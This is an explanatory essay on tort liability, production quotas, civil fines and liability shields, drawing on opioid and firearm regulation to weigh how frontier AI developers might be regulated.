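# Regulating frontier AI developers as a dangerous industry: restrictions, liability thresholds and civil fines

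## The balancing test and the four legal tools

The regulation of dangerous industries covers businesses and activities that governments permit even though they predictably injure or kill people. In the United States in 2015, vehicle accidents killed 5,376 pedestrians and 818 cyclists, and unintentional shootings killed about 489 people (Shavell 2018, *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*). Railroads carry liquefied chlorine, which can leak from a tank car and form a lethal cloud. Some deaths are expected every year, although nobody knows in advance who the victims will be. Governments allow these activities because people want to travel, hunt and buy the goods that trains deliver.

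That permission is based on a balancing test, which compares the harm an activity causes with its value and the cost of making it safer. Courts use balancing tests to decide who pays after an accident. Legislatures and agencies make similar comparisons when they set quotas, license sellers or decide the size of a fine, though they seldom write them out as arithmetic.

Lawyers now apply the same reasoning to frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Several laws define these developers by how much computation they use in training, with a threshold of 10^26 operations. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, counts only a handful, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, several of which work closely with cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft. Their main product is the foundation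 model, a mathematical function fitted to an enormous body of data. It can write software, discuss a diagnosis or carry out tasks on a computer as an agent. The same ability often creates both benefit and danger. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a model teaches programming so well that a novice learns enough to break into a stranger's crypto wallet.

### The Hand formula

The best-known balancing test in American law comes from a dispute over a sunken barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C*, carrying flour, lay at a Manhattan pier with five other barges tied outside her. Men from a tug adjusted her lines while working to free a different barge nearby. The lines gave way, all six barges drifted downriver, and a tanker's propeller broke a hole in the *Anna C*. Two tugs had pumps that could have kept her afloat, but nobody knew she was leaking because the bargee, the attendant who looked after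 her, had left 21 hours earlier. If her owner had been careless in leaving her unattended, it would have to bear part of the loss.

Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, wrote for the appeals court that no general rule could settle when a barge needs someone aboard. The answer depends on three quantities: the probability P that the barge breaks away, the gravity L of the injury if she does, and the burden B of adequate precautions. An owner who omits a precaution is liable when

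B < P × L.

The judge applied the formula without numbers. He reasoned that in a crowded wartime harbor, where barges were constantly shifting and daylight was short, a breakaway was likely enough that the owner should have kept a man aboard during working hours. He did not decide whether the owner also needed someone aboard at night, remarking that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". The owner bore a third of the loss from the sinking.

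Economists read P as the amount by which a precaution lowers the probability of the loss, which lets a court test precautions one at a time. Suppose a firm's plant has a 1% chance each year of causing a $1 billion loss. The expected harm is 1% of $1 billion, or $10 million. A precaution that halves the chance removes $5 million of expected harm. If it costs only $2 million, a firm that omits it has failed to take reasonable care and is negligent. A further $2 million precaution that removed only another $1 million of expected harm would fail the test, so the firm could omit it without being negligent.

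In practice, a court can apply the formula only to precautions it can observe and price. Shavell gives the case of a construction company with an old crane. A newer crane might prevent enough accidents to justify its cost, but the company may expect that an injured person could never prove this, and so keep the old one. A second, larger gap is that some expected harm remains even when a firm meets its duty by taking every precaution the formula requires. In the example, that harm is $5 million, and under the negligence rule the victims bear it.

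### Strict liability and the value of an activity

Strict liability moves that remaining harm onto the firm, which must pay for what it causes however careful it was. American courts apply it to a short list of activities that they class as abnormally dangerous. For the criteria they often turn to the Restatement of Torts, a summary of case law that the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practicing lawyers, publishes and revises. Section 520 of the second Restatement, which the Indiana decision *Erbrich Products Co., Inc. v. Wills* quotes, lists six factors:

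- how high the risk of harm to people, land or belongings is;
- how likely it is that any resulting harm will be great;
- whether reasonable care can remove the risk;
- how far the activity is from common usage;
- how badly the activity suits the place where it happens;
- how far its dangers outweigh its value to the community.

The last factor let a court exempt a hazardous business from strict liability because the community needed it. That factor was controversial, and Simons (2009), in *The Restatement (Third) of Torts and Traditional Strict Liability*, calls the whole six-part test "spongy and indeterminate". Section 20 of the third Restatement, reprinted in Lewis & Clark Law School's torts materials, replaced the test with two conditions. The activity must create a serious and foreseeable risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be one of common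 usage. Neither condition includes value to the community, and according to an official comment, the value people derive from the activity "is not a direct factor".

The word "direct" matters because usefulness still counts indirectly, when a court infers it from how many people engage in an activity. Simons quotes another comment on why common activities escape strict liability: once an activity has become normal, this "tends to allay concerns as to the acceptability of the activity itself". The Restatement also justifies the exception on grounds of fairness. Most drivers endanger other drivers about as much as others endanger them, whereas the neighbors of a man who keeps a tiger impose no similar risk on him.

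Blasting is the standard example of an activity that meets both conditions. Justice Molter (2024) wrote for the Indiana Supreme Court that the state has held blasters strictly liable to neighbors and bystanders for well over a century. Making polychlorinated biphenyls, a family of toxic industrial chemicals, does not qualify, according to a 1989 federal decision under Indiana law that Illinois Courts cite in their notes on jury instructions. Judges generally want the danger to lie in the activity itself. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out that judges are slow to add to the list of qualifying activities and usually refuse to hold a manufacturer strictly liable for a dangerous object after it has left the manufacturer's hands. Whether AI development belongs on the list is in dispute. Henson (2024) argues in *I Am Become Death,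 the Destroyer of Worlds* that some uses of AI do.

Shavell thinks the common-usage condition is a mistake. A blasting firm that must pay for its accidents will compare the cost of training its workers with the damages it would avoid, and the result is the same whether it is the only blaster in the county or one of fifty. Exempting common activities therefore gives up strict liability where accidents are most frequent. By this logic, exempting the few people who keep poisonous snakes would make more sense than exempting the millions who drive near cyclists. American courts have at various times classed dams, fireworks displays and the transport of hazardous substances as common. Shavell found no other country that uses the condition.

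This argument about incentives is hard to rebut when the victims are bystanders. It is weaker when the same people impose and suffer the risk, and Shavell excludes collisions between two cars from the proposal.

### Care level, activity level and external benefits

*Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell 1980) introduced the distinction on which the case for strict liability rests, between how carefully a firm does something (its care level) and how much of it the firm does (its activity level). A blasting company can put up safety barriers (care) or blast at fewer sites (activity). Negligence liability encourages it to put up the barriers, but once it has, it owes nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it has no financial reason to blast less. Under strict liability it pays for those accidents, so it counts them as a cost when deciding whether to blast at each new site.

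Whether that gives the right amount of activity depends on who receives the benefits. An external benefit is a gain to others that the company is not paid for, as when a railroad makes a town better off by more than the railroad can collect in fares. Suppose the firm in the earlier example takes the $2 million precaution and earns $3 million a year after paying for it. It still leaves $5 million of expected harm, but it also gives outsiders $4 million of benefit. The table compares this case with one where the outside benefit is zero.

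| | Firm's result under negligence | Firm's result under strict liability | Society's result if the firm operates |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 million of external benefit | gains $3 million, stays open | 3 − 5: loses $2 million, closes | 3 + 4 − 5: gains $2 million |
| No external benefit | gains $3 million, stays open | 3 − 5: loses $2 million, closes | 3 − 5: loses $2 million |

Each rule gives the right result in only one row. Strict liability closes a firm that society would do better to keep, and negligence keeps open a firm that society would do better without. The firm never receives the $4 million, so its accounts are identical in both rows and neither rule can respond to the difference.

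Shavell accepts this and proposes pairing strict liability with a subsidy equal to the external benefit. In the first row, a $4 million subsidy turns the firm's $2 million loss into a $2 million gain, so the firm stays open. In the second row, the subsidy is zero and the firm closes. Both outcomes are right, provided that someone can measure the external benefit and a legislature will fund the subsidy.

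Ramakrishnan doubts that either condition holds for a technology with as many uses as AI, and adds that a firm decides not only whether to operate, as in the simple example, but also what each product will do. A company with a generous general subsidy would still have reason to remove any useful function that exposed it to damages, since it would keep the subsidy either way. Only a subsidy tied to that function would change the choice, and few agencies could administer thousands of such subsidies.

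The boundary between care and activity is also less sharp than in the economic model. Courts can hold that a whole line of business was negligent, though they rarely do. Ramakrishnan cites *Lance v. Wyeth*, a 2014 Pennsylvania decision under which a drug company breaches its duty of care by selling a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to take. No extra precaution would have cured that breach, so the company had to stop selling the drug. Negligence can therefore apply to some activity-level decisions, mainly extreme ones. It is much less suited to making a firm do 20% less of something useful.

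### The four tools

Damages are one of several ways to change what a firm does. Four tools recur across the dangerous industries, and governments usually combine them.

A production limit caps how much of something firms may make, or forbids them to make it without permission. It sets the activity level directly and works even if no victim sues. But officials must know roughly the right quantity, because a limit that is too high or too low hurts someone.

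Sale restrictions, such as prescription requirements, control who may buy a product, from whom and on what conditions. They suit goods whose value and danger depend on the user, because they can allow some buyers and exclude others. They do little to prevent harm that occurs before the sale, in a factory or laboratory.

The liability threshold is what a claimant must prove before a company has to pay damages. Legislatures and courts can raise or lower it for a whole industry, which changes how much of its harm the industry has to pay for.

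A civil penalty, or civil fine, is money that the state collects from a company without a criminal conviction, whether or not any victim is compensated. The state can impose one for breaking a safety rule even if nobody was hurt, whereas a damages suit requires an injury.

The phrase "higher liability threshold" is confusing because people use it in two opposite senses. Taken literally, it means a harder test for the victim, which protects the industry. Used loosely, it can mean that the law holds the industry to a stricter standard, so that companies pay more often. The literal sense is safer to use. In that sense, the main standards run from lowest (easiest for the victim to meet) to highest as follows, although their exact wording varies from state to state.

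1. Strict liability: the claimant proves that the activity caused the harm.
2. Negligence: the claimant also proves that the company failed to take reasonable care.
3. Gross negligence: the failure must be an extreme departure from reasonable care.
4. Recklessness: the company must have known of a serious risk and gone ahead regardless.
5. Willful misconduct: the company must have done wrong deliberately, knowing that harm was likely or intending it.

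A liability shield goes beyond even the highest of these liability thresholds. It is a law that bars or limits suits against an industry, sometimes no matter what the claimant can prove.

If a legislature raises the liability threshold from negligence to gross negligence, it can shift losses from the firm to its victims. The firm that skips the $2 million precaution is negligent, but few courts would call a single omission of that kind an extreme departure from reasonable care. Under the higher threshold, the firm can probably save its $2 million and pay nothing, while the victims bear the $5 million of expected harm that the precaution would have prevented.

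Courts can also make negligence easier to prove without formally changing the standard. Under the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a jury may infer negligence from the accident alone. This helps when the accident has destroyed the evidence, as in an explosion. Simons considers the doctrine a better response to missing evidence than strict liability, which would exclude evidence that the firm took care.

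### The judgment-proof problem

Every standard on the ladder depends on the company being able to pay. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) studied what happens when it cannot. A party is judgment-proof if its assets and insurance fall short of the damages a court could award. For example, a firm worth $10 billion whose activity could cause $1 trillion of harm can lose at most 1% of that amount. A precaution that lowers the chance of the disaster by one percentage point saves society $10 billion in expected harm but saves the firm only $100 million. If the precaution costs $500 million, the firm has no financial reason to buy it, even though the benefit to society is twenty times the cost.

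In Ramakrishnan's fuller numerical example, an AI developer with $5 billion in assets has a 2% chance of causing a $200 billion catastrophe if it does nothing, and it can choose among three safety regimes. The table shows what each regime costs society and what it costs the developer under strict liability, given that the developer never pays more than its $5 billion.

| Safety regime | Price | Remaining risk | Developer's total cost (price plus expected damages) | Society's total cost (price plus expected harm) |
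|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

The developer does best with the basic regime and society with the comprehensive one. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives better incentives here, because a developer that meets the court's standard owes nothing. This is only partly true in the example. If courts accepted the advanced regime as reasonable care, the developer would spend $50 million and be free of liability, which beats the $60 million total for the basic regime. But the Hand formula calls for the comprehensive regime, because the step up from the advanced one costs $150 million and removes $800 million of expected harm. If courts required the comprehensive regime,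 the developer would go back to the basic one and accept a 1% chance of bankruptcy, because $60 million is still less than $200 million. If the developer considers only money, no liability standard will lead it to adopt the comprehensive regime.

One response is to require firms to hold a minimum level of assets or buy liability insurance, so that they can pay for the harm they cause. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance as solutions to the judgment-proof problem*, found drawbacks in both methods. An asset requirement can shut out small firms that do valuable work. Compulsory insurance improves safety when insurers can observe how careful firms are, but weakens it when they can't, because firms then risk the insurer's money instead of their own.

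The other response is to set rules in advance. Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* gives four considerations for choosing between rules and lawsuits: whether officials or firms know more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run. The possibility of a catastrophe strongly favors rules, because the firm may be unable to pay for the harm. Van der Merwe and colleagues also favor rules for frontier AI, with lawsuits as a supplement.

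The first consideration can point the other way, because a regulator can write good rules only if it knows which precautions work. Where it does, civil penalties avoid much of the judgment-proof problem. A fine imposed after a disaster draws on the same exhausted assets as the victims' claims, but one imposed beforehand can change the developer's decision even if it is far smaller than the harm. In Ramakrishnan's example, a strictly liable developer saves $145 million by choosing the basic regime over the comprehensive one. If inspectors would catch that choice half the time, a fine of a little over $290 million would remove the advantage, and a company with $5 billion could pay it.

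## Prescription opioids: production quotas and controlled sales

Opioids are among the most effective treatments for severe pain, but they are addictive. Hospitals inject morphine, fentanyl and hydromorphone during surgery and for advanced cancer pain, and millions of people have taken oxycodone or hydrocodone tablets at home. US law puts all five in Schedule II, the category for drugs with an accepted medical use but a high potential for abuse. The harm extends beyond patients through diversion, in which legally made drugs reach unauthorized users by theft, fraud or improper prescribing.

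The benefit and harm of prescription opioids are closely tied, as OxyContin shows. Purdue Pharma introduced it in 1996 as a tablet that treated chronic pain by releasing oxycodone slowly, but anyone who crushed the tablet got the whole dose at once. OxyContin prescriptions for pain unrelated to cancer rose from about 670,000 in 1997 to 6.2 million in 2002, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Regulatory and Enforcement Efforts* (2019). In 2017 opioids of all kinds, including heroin and illegally made fentanyl, killed 47,600 Americans. Nearly 80% of the people who began abusing illegal opioids in the 2000s had started with a prescription opioid.

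The government's two main tools against diversion are production limits and sales restrictions. Both come from the Controlled Substances Act of 1970, which Congress passed partly to carry out a United Nations drug treaty. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), a law-enforcement agency within the Justice Department, administers them.

### How the DEA sets and divides the quota

The DEA sets a separate quota for each substance every year, by weight. The process has four steps.

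1. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) estimates how much of the substance the country will need for medicine, science and reserve stocks, according to the Reagan-Udall Foundation (2025), a nonprofit that supports the FDA's work.
2. The DEA compares that estimate with sales, inventories, expected exports and manufacturers' requests. It publishes a proposal, takes comments and then fixes a national ceiling, the aggregate production quota.
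3. It divides the ceiling among the plants that make the active ingredient. Their individual manufacturing quotas may not add up to more than the ceiling.
4. It gives procurement quotas to the plants that buy the ingredient, for example to press it into tablets. These limit how much each plant may acquire.

Some plants need both kinds of individual quota. A plant that makes hydromorphone from oripavine, a chemical found in poppy straw, needs a procurement quota for the oripavine and a manufacturing quota for the hydromorphone. *Bound by Quota* (Wosińska and Graham, 2026) puts the number of plant-level decisions at about 4,000 a year, even before the DEA began splitting quotas by purpose in 2023.

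### Who may sell, and who must report

Everyone who handles these drugs, from the importer to the prescribing doctor, must register with the DEA. There are about 1.7 million registrants, and a controlled substance may legally pass only between them until it reaches a patient with a prescription. The DEA can suspend or revoke a registration, which ends the holder's right to handle the drugs.

Manufacturers and distributors must also tell the DEA when a customer places a suspicious order, such as one that is unusually large or departs from the customer's normal pattern. A distributor can see a sudden jump in a small-town pharmacy's oxycodone orders long before overdoses show up in official statistics.

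The DEA could hardly use these reports. The Inspector General found that its central database held reports from only 8 of roughly 1,400 manufacturers and distributors. The others had sent theirs to local field offices, as the rules required, and the agency could not find those reports when the reviewers asked for them. A separate database of drug shipments was often a year out of date. The DEA also rarely investigated doctors and pharmacies before registering them, and someone who had lost a registration could reapply the next day. A DEA rule on suspicious orders was still pending in July 2026, when Wosińska and Graham, in *Comments on DEA's proposed rule on manufacturing and procurement quotas*, urged the agency to finish it.

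### The oxycodone quota during the epidemic

The DEA raised the oxycodone quota more than fourfold while deaths were climbing, so the production limit did not compensate for weak control of sales, as it might have. The DEA's *Established Aggregate Production Quotas for Schedule I and II Controlled Substances* (2026) gives the 2026 figure, and the others come from the Inspector General.

| Year | National oxycodone quota (kg) |
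|---|---|
| 2002 | 34,482 |
| 2013 | 153,750 |
| 2016 | 139,150 |
| 2017 | 101,500 |
| 2018 | 95,692 |
| 2026 | 50,238 |

The DEA made its first large quota cut in 2017, about two decades after OxyContin went on sale. The Inspector General concluded that the agency had been slow to respond. The 2026 quota is 67% below the peak but 46% above the 2002 level.

The DEA had seen the problem early. It gave Purdue less oxycodone than the company requested for 2002, and told congressional auditors that it struggled to find a level that would supply patients without feeding abuse. Part of the difficulty was that the DEA relies heavily on past sales to estimate need, and sales figures don't show whether the drug reached a cancer patient or an addicted buyer at a corrupt clinic. Overprescribing therefore increased the apparent need by increasing sales.

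### What the SUPPORT Act changed

The SUPPORT Act of 2018 requires the DEA to estimate how much fentanyl, oxycodone, hydrocodone, oxymorphone and hydromorphone people divert, taking account of overdose deaths and abuse, and to reduce the quotas accordingly. If the agency raises the quota for one of these drugs from the previous year's level, it must explain why the public health benefits clearly outweigh the consequences of having more of the drug available. This balancing test is unusually explicit, and it favors caution because a cut requires no such explanation.

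The DEA could already consider diversion because its rules let it weigh "any relevant factor", and its acting head used that power to make the 2017 cut. The new law required the agency to consider diversion. It also let the agency set quotas for particular forms of a drug, such as tablets or injections, though the American Hospital Association reported that the DEA expected to do so only rarely.

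To estimate diversion, the DEA checks state prescription records for warning signs: very large prescriptions, patients who visit several doctors, and payment in cash. Commenters on the 2026 quotas objected that a patient whose doctor retires, or who loses health insurance, can show the same signs. The DEA replied that such cases are too few to matter much, but gave no count.

### The 2016 law on immediate suspensions

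The DEA's strongest measure against a company is an immediate suspension order, which stops the company from handling controlled drugs without waiting for a hearing. The DEA ordinarily issues an order to show cause instead, which lets the company keep trading while the case proceeds. From 2010 to 2017, the head of the agency took an average of 302 days to decide a case after receiving the judge's recommendation.

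The DEA can suspend a company immediately only if there is an "imminent danger to the public health or safety". The Ensuring Patient Access and Effective Drug Enforcement Act of 2016 defined that phrase narrowly, so the DEA must now show a substantial likelihood of an immediate threat that death, serious injury or drug abuse will occur without an immediate suspension. Evidence against a distributor usually concerns past shipments, and a former acting head of the DEA told the Inspector General that harm from a year earlier would not meet the new standard.

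John Mulrooney, then the DEA's chief administrative law judge, argued in a 2017 law review article that the change made it nearly impossible to suspend a distributor immediately. The law's supporters said it would give companies clearer rules and protect patients' access to medicine. According to the DEA's figures, immediate suspensions had fallen sharply well before Congress acted, which complicates the critics' case.

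| Fiscal year | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate suspension orders | 38 | 59 | 45 | 14 | 8 | 5 | 10 | 6 |

Officials gave the Inspector General several reasons for the decline. Two large operations against Florida clinics had inflated the earlier numbers. In 2012 a federal judge temporarily blocked the suspension of Cardinal Health, a major distributor, and criticized the agency's evidence, although he later let the suspension stand. Investigators and the agency's lawyers also worked together so badly that field offices became reluctant to propose suspensions. The 2016 law therefore did not cause the decline. It may still have made a recovery harder, but the Inspector General's data end too soon after its passage to show whether it did.

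### Penalties and settlements

Companies have paid for their part in the epidemic in two main ways: penalties to the federal government for breaking drug laws, and settlements of lawsuits, most of them brought by states, cities and counties. The largest and most instructive are these:

| Year | Who pays | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Purdue and three executives | $634 million | Guilty pleas over false branding of OxyContin |
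| 2017 | McKesson | $150 million | Civil penalty over unreported suspicious orders |
| 2020 | Purdue | $8.3 billion, mostly never collected | Federal criminal and civil cases |
| 2022 | McKesson, Cardinal Health and AmerisourceBergen | Up to $21 billion over 18 years | Settlement with states and local governments |
| 2022 | Johnson & Johnson | Up to $5 billion over 9 years | Settlement with states and local governments |
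| 2025 | Walgreens | $350 million | Federal civil claims over unlawful prescriptions |
| 2025 | Purdue and the Sackler family | About $7.4 billion over 15 years | Court-approved bankruptcy plan |

McKesson's 2017 penalty was a record for a distributor but less than 0.1% of the company's annual revenue of about $198 billion. The basic maximum penalty for failing to report a suspicious order was then $10,000, which the SUPPORT Act later raised to $100,000 for opioid manufacturers and distributors. Even so, the sums that could change a large distributor's decisions came from the lawsuits, years after the shipments.

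Purdue is a real example of the judgment-proof problem. After the 2007 guilty pleas, its owners, the Sackler family, withdrew about $11 billion from the company, according to the Supreme Court's 2024 opinion in *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma*. By 2020 Purdue was bankrupt. The federal government agreed to accept $225 million directly and let most of the rest of its $8.3 billion in claims compete with, or give way to, other creditors' claims. The Supreme Court then rejected a bankruptcy plan that would have protected the Sacklers from lawsuits without the claimants' consent. The replacement plan, which a judge approved in November 2025, gets most of its money from the family.

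Opioid makers in the national litigation defended themselves by arguing that they had simply followed the DEA's quotas and rules, as Quartz reported in *DEA oversight of pharmacies failed as US opioid crisis worsened*. A production limit that is set too high can therefore both permit excess supply and give the seller an excuse for it.

### What happened to overdoses when supply tightened

The best evidence on substitution comes from August 2010, seven years before the large quota cut, when Purdue replaced OxyContin with a version that was much harder to crush. Evans, Lieber and Power (2019), in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, found that heroin deaths began to climb the following month, and climbed faster in places where heroin and prescription opioids had been easier to get. They estimated that for each death the change prevented among users of prescription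 opioids, there was one additional heroin death.

That result is a serious warning for any policy that restricts a legal drug after many people have become dependent on it. It doesn't measure the effect of the quota, which was still rising in 2010. By the time the DEA made its first large cut, illegally made fentanyl had already spread. Opioid prescriptions fell by more than 36% between January 2017 and August 2019 (Anchorage Daily News, *Drug Enforcement Administration allowed huge growth in painkiller supply as overdose deaths increased*, 2019), but new prescribing guidelines and state laws were also pushing them down. Federal statistics show opioid deaths rising to about 80,000 in 2021, mainly because of illegal fentanyl, and then falling by about a third by 2024. Neither the rise nor the fall tracks the oxycodone quota, which fell throughout.

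The timing of the limits probably matters most. People who never receive an unnecessary prescription don't become addicted through it and then turn to other sources, so a tighter limit in the early 2000s could have prevented many later deaths. A cut in 2017 could still protect new patients, but it could do little for people already using heroin or fentanyl, and it risked pushing others toward those drugs.

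### Shortages for patients

Many of the 5,044 comments on the 2026 quotas came from people in chronic pain who said they had to visit several pharmacies to fill a legitimate prescription. DEA answered that the FDA listed no nationwide shortage of oxycodone or hydrocodone, and that shortages can come from manufacturing failures. Commenters also reported that distributors, following the national settlements, limit how much a pharmacy can order and may drop one whose orders rise. Both accounts may be accurate, since a pharmacy facing these limits can run out even when the national supply is adequate. Raising the quota would not help that pharmacy.

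The case against the quota is stronger for injected opioids, where misuse is far less common. Morphine injections have been on the FDA's shortage list since 2017. When one plant breaks down, another with idle equipment and staff cannot fill the gap until the DEA raises its individual quota. Brookings' *Bound by quota* (2026), a shorter version of Wosińska and Graham's paper, adds that the agency is often reluctant to raise it while the broken plant still holds unused quota, which expires at the end of the year.

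Basing quotas on past sales inflated them when doctors were overprescribing, but it can also make the shortage permanent. Suppose patients need 100 kilograms of a drug and the quota is 90. Sales can't exceed 90, so an estimate based on sales puts the need at 90. If a plant fails and sales drop to 80, the next quota may start from 80.

DEA points out that injections use less than 5% of the relevant national quotas, so a shortage of them seldom requires a higher ceiling. That answers the complaint about the total but not the complaint about moving production between plants. Delay is another old problem. A 2015 federal audit, cited in Pain News Network's *DEA Missed Deadline for Opioid Production Quotas. Will It Worsen Shortages?*, found that the agency had answered manufacturers' quota requests late every year from 2001 through 2014. The final quotas for 2026 were 35 days late, according to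 Anson's *DEA Cuts Oxycodone Supply, But Raises Production of Morphine in Surprise Move* (2026). DEA's list of notices shows that the agency adjusted the 2026 hydromorphone quota under the law's drug-shortage provision in November of that year, with less than two months left to use it.

Wosińska argues in *Fixing the controlled substance quota system* (September 2026) for moving the system to the FDA. That would give the decision to officials who know more about medical need. They would still need others to tell them how much of the drug was being diverted, and most diversion happens in clinics, pharmacies and homes, after the quota has limited production.

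### Why a quota was possible at all

The DEA can run a quota because opioids can be weighed and a limited number of licensed plants produce them legally. Wosińska and Graham count a little over 350 combinations of manufacturer and drug on the market for all Schedule II medicines. Each plant keeps records and needs a registration, which it can lose, so inspectors can check its output against its quota. People who propose capping computing power to limit AI development are looking for a similarly countable input. Quotas don't control illegal fentanyl because its makers don't apply for them. Even for legal opioids, the count covers only how much the plants produce. The DEA quadrupled the oxycodone quota when it could measure production accurately but knew little about who was taking the pills.

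## Firearms and vaccines: limits on the right to sue

Lawsuits by states, cities and counties produced most of the money that opioid companies have agreed to pay. The same kind of plaintiffs sued gun companies in the late 1990s, but Congress barred most of those suits in 2005. It had limited suits against vaccine makers in 1986. Both laws raise the liability threshold to protect the supply of a product, guns because Americans have a constitutional right to own them and vaccines because they stop children from catching and spreading disease.

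### The firearms act and the suits behind it

In 1998 Chicago sued 22 gun manufacturers, 12 gun stores and four distributors for creating a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the public. The city cited what gun violence cost its police, fire department and public hospital. New Orleans argued instead that manufacturers should have adopted technology that lets only the registered owner fire a gun. Plaintiffs from 30 states brought similar suits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act* (2025).

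Supporters of limiting suits against gun companies warned that one successful suit could destroy the industry. Opponents answered that gun companies were involved in only 57 of about 10 million tort suits filed between 1993 and 2003. That count is a weak rebuttal because one city suing over years of policing costs can seek more money than thousands of ordinary claimants combined.

The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act bars civil suits against makers, importers, distributors and dealers over harm that someone else causes by using a gun unlawfully. It has six exceptions:

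- someone directly harmed may sue a person convicted of transferring a gun while knowing that the recipient would use it in a serious crime;
- a seller may be liable for negligent entrustment (handing a gun to someone likely to misuse it), or for negligence that consists of breaking a safety statute;
- a company may be liable if it knowingly violated a law "applicable to the sale or marketing" of guns and the violation was a proximate cause of the harm, meaning a sufficiently direct one;
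- a buyer may sue for breach of contract or warranty;
- an injured person may sue over a defect in design or manufacture;
- the US Attorney General may sue to enforce federal gun laws.

The exception for defects does not apply when the shot resulted from a deliberate act that was a crime. In *Adames v. Sheahan* (2009), a 13-year-old had taken the magazine out of his father's pistol, believed it was empty and killed a friend. The Illinois Supreme Court held that the shooting was a criminal act, so the friend's parents could not sue Beretta for leaving out a device that stops a pistol from firing without its magazine.

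Earlier versions of the bill would have allowed suits where a company's gross negligence or recklessness was a proximate cause of death or injury, but Congress dropped that clause. Suppose a manufacturer could prevent $500,000 of expected harm by no longer supplying a dealer whose guns keep turning up at crime scenes, and would lose $50,000 in profit by doing so. Continuing to supply the dealer is negligent under the Hand formula, but the manufacturer normally owes nothing under the act unless it knowingly broke a relevant law.

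### What counts as a law about selling guns

Most of the litigation since 2005 has concerned the third exception, which lawyers call the predicate exception because the claimant must first show a violation of some other law. Almost any statute can apply to a gun sale in some circumstances, so if every statute counted, the exception would leave the act with little effect.

New York City relied on a state law against criminal nuisance. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the claim in 2008 but refused to limit the exception to laws that mention firearms. It said the exception also covers laws that courts had already applied to gun sales and laws that clearly implicate those sales. The Ninth Circuit rejected a similar nuisance claim in California the next year. In 2007, however, an Indiana appeals court had let the city of Gary sue under the state's general nuisance statute.

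Claimants have done better when they could allege that the defendant violated a gun law. In *Williams v. Beemiller* (2012), a New York court let a wounded student sue over a pistol that came from a single sale of 87 handguns to a trafficker. The complaint alleged violations of federal record-keeping rules, which plainly govern gun sales.

The families of people killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School in 2012 found another way around the limits on suing. They sued Remington, the maker of the killer's Bushmaster rifle, under Connecticut's law against unfair trade practices. They argued that its advertising promoted the rifle for "waging war and killing human beings", and that this had appealed to the killer, who had dreamed of joining the army. In 2019 the Connecticut Supreme Court let the case proceed, reasoning that states have traditionally dealt with the reckless marketing of dangerous goods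 through consumer-protection law rather than gun law.

The families settled for $73 million in 2022, so no jury decided whether the advertising had influenced the killer. Remington had gone bankrupt in 2018 and again in 2020, and its insurers paid the settlement. Without that insurance, the families could have overcome the liability shield and still faced a defendant that could not pay, which is the judgment-proof problem.

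### Mexico's suit and the Supreme Court

Mexico sued seven American gun manufacturers and a distributor in 2021. It estimated that smugglers bring 200,000 guns a year into the country. It alleged that the companies had aided and abetted this trafficking by supplying dealers they knew to be selling illegally, imposing too few controls on their distributors, and designing and marketing guns to appeal to drug cartels. The First Circuit accepted this theory in 2024.

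The Supreme Court unanimously rejected Mexico's lawsuit against gun manufacturers in June 2025. Justice Kagan wrote that a manufacturer is "not an accomplice to every unaffiliated retailer" that breaks the law, as quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025). Mexico had not identified particular illegal sales that the manufacturers helped bring about. A manufacturer that fails to police a dealer does not normally participate in the dealer's crime, and the military-style rifles that cartels like are also popular with lawful buyers.

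Just Security's *SCOTUS Rules for Gun Manufacturers in Mexico Suit But Denies Blanket Immunity* stresses that the decision left the predicate exception standing. Two justices suggested limits on future suits. According to the Federalist Society, Justice Thomas asked whether a claimant needs an earlier ruling that the company broke the law. Such a requirement would block a suit like the Sandy Hook families', which alleged a violation that no court had yet found. Justice Jackson thought Mexico's suit failed because Mexico had identified no statutory violation, and wrote that Congress meant to leave gun regulation to legislatures instead of judges.

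### State laws written to fit the exception

The exception requires a violation of a law about selling guns, and a state can pass such a law. New York did so in 2021. Its statute forbids gun companies to endanger public safety through their sales or marketing and requires "reasonable controls and procedures" to keep guns from unlawful buyers, as the state explained in its *Brief in Opposition* (2026). California and New Jersey have comparable laws. Under such a law, the manufacturer that keeps supplying the suspect dealer may be breaking a statute. The state has in effect restored something close to negligence liability, although the federal act still requires a knowing violation.

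The firearm industry's trade association challenged New York's law before anyone had won a case under it. The Second Circuit upheld the law in July 2025, but only against a facial challenge, which fails if the law has some valid applications. Companies may still argue that federal law blocks a particular suit, according to JURIST's *US federal appeals court upholds New York law* (2025). Judge Jacobs agreed with the result but complained that the state had "contrived a broad public nuisance statute" for one industry, according to Insurance Journal's *Supreme Court Nixes Challenge to New York Law* (2026). The Third Circuit rejected a challenge to New Jersey's law as premature in 2023.

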